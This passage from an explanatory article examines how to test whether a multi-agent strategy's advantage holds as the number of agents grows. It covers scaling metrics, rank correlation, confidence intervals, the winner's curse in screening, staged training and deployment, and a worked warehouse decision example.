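The share of the score retained makes sense only if zero on the scale means something. If every score were 100 points higher, A would fall from 180 to 120 and appear to retain 67 per cent. Welfare efficiency, which Willis and colleagues use, sets the zero at the worst total the game allows:

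(U − U_min) / (U_max − U_min),

where U is the total reward of all players over all rounds.

The share of the advantage retained is unreliable when the original advantage is small. If A led by 1 point, give or take 2, with four agents, dividing by that lead would turn noise into very large percentages. Reporting the advantage in points at each number of agents is better.

A single slope can hide a sudden change. Strategy A lost 2 points per doubling between 4 and 16 agents and 20 points per doubling between 64 and 256, so its overall slope of −9.8 points per doubling describes neither part of the curve.

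The crossover size usually falls between two tested sizes. A leads by 8 points with 16 agents and trails by 6 with 64, so a straight line between those results, with the number of agents on a logarithmic scale, reaches zero 8/14 of the way along, at 16 × 4^(8/14) ≈ 35 agents. The same calculation puts the crossover between Choe's policy and OnlineGGO in the small warehouse at about 733 agents. It is safer to report this as "between 700 and 800", because the real curves may bend. Two strategies can also cross more than once.

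The worst result is useful when the number of agents will vary in use, but it depends on the range tested. Without the runs at 256 agents, A's worst result would be 60.

For robot swarms, Milner and colleagues propose dividing the percentage change in performance by the percentage change in the number of robots:

S = [(P(N + m) − P(N)) / P(N)] / (m / N).

They call a swarm scalable if S is above 0 and superlinearly scalable if it is above 1. Between 0 and 1, total output rises but output per robot falls. In their warehouse, going from 5 to 150 robots gives S = 0.23, but the last step, from 100 to 150, gives −0.14. A single value for the whole range would hide the decline at the end, so it is useful to report S for each step, as they do.

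### Rank correlation

With many strategies, a tester can compare the whole ranking at two sizes. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [m(m² − 1)],

where m is the number of strategies and d is the difference between a strategy's two ranks. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

As an example, take six of the prisoner's dilemma strategies that Knight and colleagues ranked as invaders. Ranked only against one another, they come out as follows:

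| Strategy | N = 2 | N = 7 | N = 14 | d² between N = 2 and N = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Defector | 2 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Predator | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| ZD-Extort-4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| PSO Gambler 2_2_2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Evolved FSM 16 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 25 |

The last column adds up to 52, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 52)/(6 × 35) ≈ −0.49 between N = 2 and N = 14. The order is the same at N = 7 and N = 14, so ρ = 1 between them.

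These six strategies are only an illustration, chosen because their ranks change so much. Even six fairly chosen strategies would be too few, since two random orderings of six would give a correlation at least this far from zero about 36 per cent of the time. Knight and colleagues publish a heatmap of rank correlations between population sizes, which is better evidence.

The full ranking can change even when the correlation among six strategies is 1. Collective Strategy fell from 11th to 23rd between N = 7 and N = 14 because strategies outside the six overtook it. Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps between strategies. The third- and fourth-best invaders at N = 14 both had an average takeover probability of 20.14 per cent, so a swap between them would mean little.

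### Scores that change by arithmetic

Some scores rise or fall with the number of agents even if each agent does as well as before. When Díez and Aznar increased the number of exploring robots from two to four, total reward and total distance travelled both slightly more than doubled. The number of sectors visited, which was the goal, rose by only 24 per cent.

Other scores, such as the share of runs in which every robot arrives, automatically get worse as robots are added. *CAMAR* (Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik, 2025), a set of navigation tests for simulated robots, avoids this by defining success as the share of robots that arrive.

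Another of their measures, makespan, is the time until the last agent arrives, which does depend on team size even without congestion. If travel times were spread evenly between 50 and 150 steps, the last of 4 agents would arrive after 130 steps on average, and the last of 64 after 148.

Takeover probabilities need a similar correction. A newcomer that is no better or worse than the rest takes over a population of N with probability 1/N, so a falling probability can go with a growing advantage:

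| Evolved FSM 16 as an invader | N = 3 | N = 7 | N = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of taking over | 42% | 25% | 21% |
| Chance for an equally good newcomer | 33% | 14% | 7% |
| Ratio | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

Even welfare efficiency can change with group size when behaviour does not. In the collective risk game of Willis and colleagues, a group in which nobody contributes has an efficiency of (n/2 − 1)/(2n − 1) for an even group size n. This rises from 14 per cent for n = 4 to 24 per cent for n = 64, so a program that never contributes would appear to improve in larger groups.

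A tester can correct for this by rescaling efficiency so that zero is the result when nobody contributes. Willis and colleagues measured efficiency after users had copied one another's choices. On the new scale, their result falls from 57 to 50 per cent for groups of four, and from 23 to −2 per cent for groups of 64.

### Averages that hide collapses

Suppose a strategy scores 90 in 80 of 100 runs and 0 in the other 20. Its mean is 72, but its interquartile mean is 90, because that measure leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, including all 20 collapses.

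Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, recommend the interquartile mean because it is less sensitive to a few extreme results than the ordinary mean. This is useful for comparing typical performance, but in a size sweep the extreme results may be the main finding. They also recommend performance profiles, which show the share of runs that score above each threshold. A profile would show, for example, that a fifth of the runs scored 0.

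A run's average can also hide a collapse among some of its agents. With 10,000 agents on the map of Berlin, Choe's policy completed an average of 8.2 tasks per agent in 2,500 steps, but 0.63 per cent of agents, about 63 in each run, completed none. In the large warehouse, every agent completed at least six tasks.

Some agents have longer journeys than others, so Choe also calculated how many tasks each could complete if it took the shortest paths on an empty map. Agents reached an average of 94 per cent of this limit in the warehouse and 62 per cent in Berlin. The gap between the two maps therefore does not come from longer journeys, and Choe suspects that congestion in particular places causes it.

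### Ceilings and weak baselines

A test that is too easy cannot show which of two strategies is stronger. Gorsane and colleagues found that by 2021 the best published win rates on most of 14 popular StarCraft maps were close to 100 per cent. Two strategies that both win 99 per cent of battles with five soldiers may still differ greatly with 25.

One measure can reach its maximum while another still shows a difference between methods. Pshenitsyn and colleagues calculate a coordination score as 1 − C/(N × T), where C is the number of collisions and T the maximum number of steps. On random maps, two learning methods both scored 1.000, but 83 per cent of agents reached their goals with one and only 12 per cent with the other. Agents that hardly move rarely collide, so a coordination score means little without the success rate.

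The baseline can also fail. On a crowded map with 600 agents, Choe's policy had 11 times RHCR's throughput (9.78 compared with 0.89), after nearly matching it in tests with 8 to 64 agents on smaller maps. The gap grew because RHCR hit its ten-second limit for a round of planning 46 to 49 times per test case. Another learned method, SILLM-BD, reached 10.44, so Choe's policy was 6 per cent behind the best rival. A fair sweep compares a strategy with the strongest available baseline at each size, which may not be the same one throughout.

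Rescaling scores can hide a decline that all strategies share. To combine tasks with different scoring systems, Gorsane and colleagues set the lowest return of any algorithm on a task to 0 and the highest to 1. Suppose a tester did this separately for each number of agents. Three strategies that scored 80, 70 and 60 with 4 agents and 8, 7 and 6 with 64 agents would get 1, 0.5 and 0 both times, although all three scores had fallen by nine-tenths. Using the same minimum and maximum for every number of agents would avoid this.

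### Confidence intervals and too few runs

A 95 per cent confidence interval for the average of r independent runs is

mean ± t · s/√r,

where s is the standard deviation of the results. The multiplier t is 4.30 for 3 runs, 2.26 for 10, and close to 1.96 for large numbers. With 10,000 agents, the results of Choe's three training runs give very different intervals on two of the maps:

| Map | Throughput of the three policies | 95% interval |
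|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 42.27, 42.39, 42.28 | 42.2 to 42.5 |
| Paris | 33.62, 31.10, 34.81 | 28.5 to 37.9 |

On the Paris map, all three policies beat the best rival's 30.89, but the interval includes 30.89, so policies from further training runs might on average do no better than the rival. More test cases would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between training runs. With ten training runs and the same spread, the interval would shrink from ±4.7 to about ±1.4.

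A change in one strategy's advantage over another is harder to measure than a single score. Suppose the average score for each strategy at each size has a typical error of 1 point. The difference between two strategies at one size has an error of about 1.4 points. The change in that difference between two sizes combines four averages and has an error of 2 points, so getting it down to 1 point takes four times as many runs for each average. Starting both strategies from the same positions can reduce the error, because some of the luck cancels out.

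An advantage can be statistically clear with 4 agents and unclear with 64 even if it hasn't shrunk, because results with 64 agents may vary more. To show that it shrank, a tester needs a confidence interval for the change in the advantage between 4 and 64 agents.

Detecting rare collapses also takes many runs. If a strategy collapses in 5 per cent of runs, ten runs have a 60 per cent chance of including no collapse. It takes 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

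Gorsane and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning published from 2016 to 2022 and found that a third of them lacked a proper measure of uncertainty.

The choice of tests can change the result of a comparison. In published data from 14 StarCraft maps, the learning algorithm QMIX did better than another, VDN. On a subset of six maps, two easy, two medium and two hard, the difference disappeared. Testers can select agent counts in the same way, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a method can look strong because of a particular agent count. Testers can guard against this by choosing the agent counts in advance, reporting results for all of them, and labelling any they add later.

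### Why a good fit can fail at larger sizes

Suppose each agent sends one request a minute to a service that can answer 100 a minute. In tests with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 agents, the service answers 99, 98, 97, 96 and 95 per cent of requests within a minute. A line that falls by one point per doubling fits these results exactly and predicts 94 per cent with 128 agents.

128 agents send 28 more requests a minute than the service can answer. Within four minutes, more than 100 requests are waiting, and from then on every new request waits longer than a minute. In a long run, the share of requests answered in time falls to nearly zero. This failure can't be seen in the calculated margin of error, which reflects only how far the results lie from the line, and here they lie exactly on it. Knowing the service's capacity would help more than fitting a better curve.

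For the warehouse swarm of Milner and colleagues, a straight line fitted to the results for 5 to 60 robots accounts for 99 per cent of the variation and predicts 153 deliveries with 150 robots, but the actual figure was 69. The collapse of Müller's learned policy would be just as hard to predict from tests with up to eight robots.

One check is to fit the curve without the largest tested size and see how well it predicts the result there. A failure shows that the curve is unreliable, but a success is only weak evidence about larger numbers of agents, because a threshold may lie just beyond the tested range. In the invented example, a line fitted to the results for 4 to 32 agents would have predicted the result for 64 exactly.

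### Is there an agreed standard?

Neither multi-agent learning nor swarm robotics appears to have a generally accepted standard for measuring whether a result persists as the number of agents changes. Several proposals cover parts of the problem.

The protocol by Gorsane and colleagues for cooperative learning in general includes ten training runs, 95 per cent confidence intervals and public raw data, but no tests with different numbers of agents.

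Pshenitsyn and colleagues extend that protocol to navigation and come closest to a standard sweep. Their hardest level tests policies on unfamiliar street maps with different numbers of agents, and testers must plot every measure against the number of agents. The middle level varies both the number of agents and the density of obstacles but combines the results, so a decline in its overall score could come from either change. Testers do only three training runs by default, and at the hardest level even these are preferred but not required.

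Papers use the word "scalability" to mean different things. In *POGEMA* (2024), a benchmark for path-finding on grids, the scalability score compares the growth in computing time with the growth in the number of agents, so a method could score well even if its agents were stuck in a jam. For swarms, Harwell and Gini use the word for the share of performance that comes from cooperation rather than independent work. They adapt a formula for how much a program gains from running on several processors.

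Milner and colleagues found in 2023 that researchers had no common quantitative definition of scalability. Some call a swarm scalable if its performance does not fall as it grows, while others require performance to rise. *A Comprehensive Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Coordination, Communication, and System Architecture* (2026) reports that research on underwater swarms also lacks standard benchmarks and shared measures, which makes direct comparisons between algorithms unreliable.

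## The risk of committing to a small-scale winner

When a designer picks the best of many strategies in a small test, part of the winner's score comes from luck and from traits that help only in small groups. That part tends to grow with the number of candidates, so it matters most for automated searches, which can compare thousands.

### The best of 100 candidates

Suppose a designer tests 100 strategies with 4 agents, picks the best and uses it with 64. Put the scores at each size on a scale where the average candidate scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Let X be a strategy's score with 4 agents and Y its score with 64. If the two are jointly normal with correlation r, then

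Y = rX + √(1 − r²) · Z,

where Z has an average of 0 and is unrelated to X. Z stands for everything that affects the strategy only at the larger size. Picking the highest X reveals nothing about Z, so the winner's large-scale score is on average r times its small-scale score.

The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is about 2.5 on average. The winner of the small test therefore averages 2.5 with 4 agents but only 2.5r with 64. The same calculation for other numbers of candidates gives:

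| Candidates | Winner's small-scale score | Large-scale score, r = 0.9 | r = 0.3 | r = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.46 | −0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 0.97 | −0.97 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.47 | 1.16 | −1.16 |

The winner keeps most of its lead when r = 0.9 but loses 70 per cent of it when r = 0.3. At r = 0.3, the best of 100 candidates has roughly a one in five chance of being worse than the average candidate at the larger size. Testing more candidates still helps a little, but the gap between the test score and the score at the larger size grows from 1.1 with 10 candidates to 2.7 with 10,000. When r = −0.3, a random choice would be better, and each extra candidate makes the expected result worse.

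A designer can estimate r by running a random sample of candidates at both sizes and calculating a rank correlation. But the correlation can be misleadingly high if many candidates are broken. Suppose half of them score 0 at both sizes. The other half average 4 at both sizes, with a standard deviation of 1, and their scores at the two sizes have a correlation of −0.3. The correlation across all candidates is then 0.86, even though the working candidates that score higher at the small size tend to score lower at the large one. The designer should therefore also calculate the correlation without the obvious failures.

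### Luck in the test

So far, X has been a strategy's true average with 4 agents, but a real test also contains noise. If the noise has variance v, compared with a variance of 1 for the true scores, the winner of 100 candidates has an average large-scale score of

2.5r / √(1 + v).

If luck varies as much as true quality (v = 1), the winner's measured score averages 3.5, but its true small-scale score averages only 1.8. Its large-scale score averages 1.6 for r = 0.9, 0.5 for r = 0.3 and −0.5 for r = −0.3. With four times as many runs per candidate, these averages become 2.0, 0.7 and −0.7. More runs therefore help when r is positive, but no number of runs with 4 agents can raise the average for r = 0.3 above 0.75. When r is negative, more accurate measurement makes the designer more likely to pick a strategy that does badly at large scale.

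Testing the winner again on fresh cases shows how much of its score was luck. *CVEvolve* (2026) reports such a test for algorithms that three automated searches found for processing scientific data. Their errors were 0.11, 0.20 and 0.46 on the data used for development and 0.12, 0.23 and 0.50 on data held back from the search. The held-back data may have been harder, but we would also expect errors to rise in all three cases if the searches had selected algorithms partly for lucky scores. A fresh test with 4 agents would not show how much of the winner's score depends on there being only 4.

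### How screening loses future winners

The opposite mistake is to reject a strategy that would have won at the larger size. Such a strategy may look mediocre with few agents, as Evolved FSM 16 did in populations of two. Nobody notices the mistake, because the rejected strategy is never tested at the larger size.

Suppose the designer again has 100 candidates, with no measurement noise. The table shows how often the best large-scale candidate is among the top 20 in the small test. It also compares taking the small-scale winner with retesting the top ten at the larger size and taking the best of those.

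| Correlation r | Best large-scale candidate is in the top 20 | Large-scale score if the designer takes the winner | Large-scale score if the designer retests the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 46% | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| −0.3 | 5% | −0.75 | 1.0 |

Testing all 100 candidates at the larger size would give 2.5. With r = 0.3, retesting only the top ten achieves most of that with a tenth as many large-scale tests. This is the main argument for keeping several candidates, since even a weak small-scale test is useful for producing a shortlist. With r = −0.3, however, ten candidates picked at random would do better than the top ten, giving 1.5 instead of 1.0.

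### Staged screening

Screening in several stages spreads the risk. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) describes a common method called successive halving: test all candidates for a while, throw out the worst half, and repeat until one remains. Each round has about the same total budget, so the survivors get longer tests.

A designer could increase the number of agents instead. The first round would test 64 candidates with 4 agents each. Every later round would halve the candidates and double the agents per candidate, until the sixth tested 2 candidates with 128 agents each. Every round would take 256 agent-runs, for a total of 1,536, compared with 8,192 to test all 64 candidates with 128 agents.

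This saving depends on a high correlation between the rankings at different budgets. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that without it, successive halving may discard the eventual winner early. *Hyperband* (2016) proves that the method returns a nearly best candidate if the budget is large enough, in a setting where a candidate's score approaches its final value as its budget grows. But a longer test with 4 agents only approaches the true score with 4 agents, so the proof doesn't rule out discarding a strategy that does badly in small groups and well in large ones.

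The assumption is most plausible when each stage is similar to the next. For example, rankings in the prisoner's dilemma changed much less between populations of 7 and 14 than between 2 and 14. Keeping density constant between stages may also help. The assumption is likely to fail if a critical size or a crossover lies between two stages.

Automated searches for programs often use the same idea. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score well. Its evaluation cascade puts candidates through increasingly comprehensive tests, so weak ones drop out before the tests that need the most computation. *Large Language Model-Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* (2026) describes a similar cascade in a search for better optimisation methods. Each candidate first runs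 for 500 steps on small problems. Only those in the top 20 per cent of all candidates so far go on to run for 1,000 steps on the full set of problems.

If a cascade never tests the candidates it rejects, there is no way to tell whether it was right to reject them. *EvoAlloc* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fully tests a random 30 per cent of the candidates it would otherwise skip, and uses the results to revise its screening rules. On two tasks, the system matched the final score of a search that fully tested every candidate, while running 59 to 82 per cent fewer full tests. It did worse without the random checks. Neither task varied the number of agents, but the same check would work for strategies screened at small scale. Running some of the rejected strategies with the larger number of agents would show whether the screen is discarding good ones.

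### How two automated searches checked their finds

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve algorithms that compute strategies for games with hidden information, such as poker. They measured exploitability, the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply to the others, so lower is better. They ran the search on four small games, then tested the resulting algorithms on 14 others.

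One find, called VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 games. To see which parts mattered, Li and colleagues removed them one at a time (an ablation study). They also built a simplified version from the three most important parts. Converted from their logarithmic scores, the typical exploitability compared with the full version was:

| Change to VAD-CFR | The four games used in the search | The 14 other games |
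|---|---|---|
| Without adjusting to fluctuations | 7 times | 1.07 times |
| Without a boost for promising, little-used actions | 9 times | 1.6 times |
| Without a 500-round delay before averaging strategies | 180,000 times | 100 times |
| Simplified version | 6 times | 0.76 times |

The adjustment to fluctuations mattered a lot in the search games but hardly at all elsewhere. The simplified version was much worse on the search games and about a quarter better on the others. Someone who looked only at the search games would have kept the parts that did not generalise.

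Li and colleagues used results from the 14 games to decide what to keep in the simplified version, so those games were no longer a fresh test of it. For their second algorithm, they added a fresh test on thousands of random games with three to five players, and both the full and simplified versions beat all the established methods. The study reports only one search per algorithm and no game with more than five players, so it provides evidence about unfamiliar games but not about large populations.

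A second study did vary the number of agents. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents play a game in which they combine elements to discover new ones, such as water and fire to make steam. A language model wrote programs that decide which agents learn about which past combinations, and each program was scored by how many different elements the group discovered. The searches themselves always used ten agents, and the best programs from five searches beat the best standard method by an average of 33 per cent.

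The same programs also beat standard methods by 17 per cent with 6 agents and by 49 per cent with 20. They still led by 16 per cent when language models replaced the simple agents used in the search, and they did better in four altered versions of the game.

The programs may have carried over because several share only elements that fewer than 20 to 40 per cent of agents own, a rule that makes sense in a group of any size. When Colas and colleagues kept the timing and recipients of the messages but chose the content at random, the average score of the top programs fell from 88 to 67, about the same as with no sharing. Each agent could receive at most 20 messages per step, so choosing well may matter more when more agents have something to share. But the programs require information about what every agent has, which may be impractical to provide with hundreds of agents. A test with 20 agents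 also only doubles the number used in the search.

### Scoring and training at several sizes

A search can reduce this risk by scoring every candidate at several group sizes. If compute is proportional to the number of agents, running a candidate once each with 4, 16 and 64 agents takes 21 times as much compute as running it only with 4. Testing only a shortlist at the larger sizes takes far less.

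How the search combines the scores also matters. Suppose scores with 4 agents correlate at 0.3 with the score at the planned size, scores with 16 agents correlate at 0.7 with it, and the two correlate at 0.5 with each other. Their average correlates at only 0.58 with the score at the planned size, so the 16-agent score alone would predict it better. An average makes more sense if the number of agents will vary in use. If a collapse at any size would be unacceptable, the search should rank candidates by their worst result.

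A learned strategy can also be trained with varying numbers of agents, so that it encounters both sparse and crowded situations. Choosing 4, 8, 16 or 32 agents with equal probability gives an average of 15 per episode, which takes nearly four times as much computation as always using 4. If training instead divides the computation equally among the four sizes, smaller groups come up more often and the average falls to 8.5. The strategy may still perform slightly worse at each size than one trained only for that size.

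Another approach is to increase the population in stages. Long, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used the following procedure:

1. Train several separate sets of agents in a small game.
2. Double the population by combining two sets, or by copying one.
3. Train all the resulting combinations in the larger game.
4. Keep the sets that now do best, and repeat.

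Long and colleagues kept several sets of agents because the best agents in a small game may not be the ones that adapt best to a larger one. In a game where sheep look for grass and avoid wolves, they started with 3 sheep and 2 wolves and doubled the numbers in stages to 24 and 16. At that size, their sheep earned about ten times as much as the best sheep trained without stages. Doubling the numbers without selecting among sets also beat training from scratch in the larger games, but by less. All the sheep faced wolves trained with Long and colleagues' method, so the exact advantage depends on those opponents.

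This approach requires extra training. With two sets of sheep and two of wolves, there are three ways to double each kind, which gives nine combinations to train at every stage. Long and colleagues trained them in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

*Multi-Agent Systems*, a thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, combines this method with work on adapting to new surroundings and unfamiliar partners. Some recent methods avoid growing the population during training. Choe's path-finding policies, for example, were trained with around a hundred agents and then run with 10,000 without further training. Training in stages is more useful when agents need to behave differently in a large group than in a small one, since copying a finished policy to more agents cannot provide the new behaviour.

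### Large teams built from small units

Small-scale winners can also serve as parts of a larger team. Douglas, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Building Large-Scale Drone Defenses from Small-Team Strategies*, simulated drones that protect a target from attackers. Every defender follows one of several simple rules, such as intercepting an attacker on its predicted path. The method has four stages:

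1. An evolutionary search finds good teams of up to eight defenders against up to five attackers.
2. A program splits a large attack into groups and decides how many defenders should face each group. Eight attackers might become groups of five and three, facing seven and three defenders.
3. The program assembles large teams from various successful small teams and tests them in the full simulation.
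4. It corrects each small team's estimated win rate according to how the large teams containing it performed.

The correction in stage 4 is a weighted average:

new estimate = (200 × old estimate + n × large-scale win rate) / (200 + n),

where n is the number of large-scale simulations that included the small team. A team that won 90 per cent of small battles but was part of large teams that won 40 per cent of 200 simulations would drop to 65 per cent. The program then uses it less often.

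Some rules worked well only in small battles, and Douglas and colleagues warn that testing only at small scale "risks over-committing to heuristics that collapse when scaled up". With 20 attackers and 30 defenders, the best team from stage 3 won 69 per cent of simulations, while an evolutionary search that worked directly with large teams reached 13 per cent. With 20 attackers and 26 defenders, the correction raised the average win rate of the top tenth of teams from 22 to 45 per cent.

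Stage 2 multiplies the groups' success rates, which assumes that the groups do not affect one another. This is only roughly true, so the full simulations in stage 3 are necessary. When Douglas and colleagues recombined individual defenders instead of whole small teams, the results were poor because the defenders' rules worked well only in particular combinations. The method suits tasks that split into nearly separate parts, and it would be harder to apply to robots that all need the same doorway. The simulations also assume that each drone sees every other drone perfectly.

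*Scalable Strategies for Cooperative and Competitive Multi-Agent Systems* (Douglas, 2026) summarises later work in which the program groups attackers by location and assigns small teams accordingly, instead of using one fixed plan.

### Staged deployment with a stopping rule

Even a good test leaves out some real conditions, so a designer can also add agents gradually in real use, after setting a stopping rule that defines which results will end the expansion. A warehouse might double its robots every week unless deliveries per robot fall by more than 20 per cent or a jam lasts more than ten minutes. If either happens, it goes back to the last number of robots that worked.

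Going from 4 robots to 256 takes six doublings. If normal variation has a 5 per cent chance of triggering the rule after each one, a good strategy will trigger it at least once 26 per cent of the time. A second measurement before stopping would reduce false alarms but let a failing strategy run for longer. Each stage also has to last long enough for slow problems to appear, such as the traffic jam that built up over thousands of steps on Choe's map of Paris.

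Gradually switching agents to a new rule within a full population is a different test from adding agents. As in the side-door example, a rule may work well when the first few robots adopt it but not when all of them do. In this test, the designer should increase the share of agents using the new rule and expect that problems may appear only once nearly all of them have switched.

Staged deployment also misses rare events that affect all agents at once. Waymo could have expanded its robotaxi fleet over many ordinary weeks without learning how a citywide power cut would affect requests for help. Designers need to simulate such events separately.

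### What small tests are good for

A test with 4 agents needs about a 64th of the resources of one with 256, and it is enough to find programs that crash, robots that cannot reach their destinations and agents that misread their instructions. If half of 1,000 candidates have such faults, small tests remove 500 before anyone runs a large one. The cause of a failure is also easier to find with only four agents to trace. Small tests don't suit strategies that need many agents to work at all, such as robots linking up to cross a gap.

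Searching with small teams can also find strategies that a direct search with large teams would miss. In the drone simulations, large teams had too many combinations to search, while small teams provided parts that worked. A result found with ten agents can even become stronger with 20, as happened with the programs of Colas and colleagues. In these cases, the small tests worked well for producing candidates, which the researchers then checked at larger sizes.

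### Choosing between two rules for a warehouse

In an invented example, a warehouse has 64 robots that make 90 deliveries an hour under rule B. Rule A did 10 per cent better than B with 4 robots and 4 per cent better with 16. The manager estimates a 70 per cent chance that all 64 robots would make 100 deliveries an hour under A, and a 30 per cent chance that they would jam and make only 20.

If the switch were permanent, A would average 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 deliveries an hour, so the manager should keep B even though A won both small tests. A would be the better choice only if its chance of working were above 87.5 per cent.

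A trial with 64 robots would cost the equivalent of 500 deliveries. Suppose it reveals the problem in 80 per cent of cases where A would jam, and A always passes if it would work. If A passes, its chance of working rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 92 per cent, which is enough for the manager to switch from B to A. If the trial revealed the problem in only half of those cases, a pass would raise the chance to 82 per cent. The manager would then keep B whatever the result, so the trial would be a waste of money.

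Now suppose that the manager can switch back. A stopping rule returns the warehouse to B after eight hours of jamming, which limits the loss to 8 × (90 − 20) = 560 deliveries. A jam may also damage goods, at a cost equal to another 5,000 deliveries. The expected costs of trying A are:

| | Jam costs only time | Jam also damages goods |
|---|---|---|
| Switch at once, with the stopping rule | 168 deliveries | 1,668 deliveries |
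| Trial first, then switch with the stopping rule | 534 deliveries | 834 deliveries |

Either way, the expected gain is 0.7 × 10 = 7 deliveries an hour. If a jam only causes delays, the manager should skip the trial and switch at once, which breaks even after 24 hours of operation. If a jam also damages goods, the manager should run the trial first, and the switch breaks even after about 119 hours. If jams damage goods and the warehouse will close in 100 hours, the manager should keep B.
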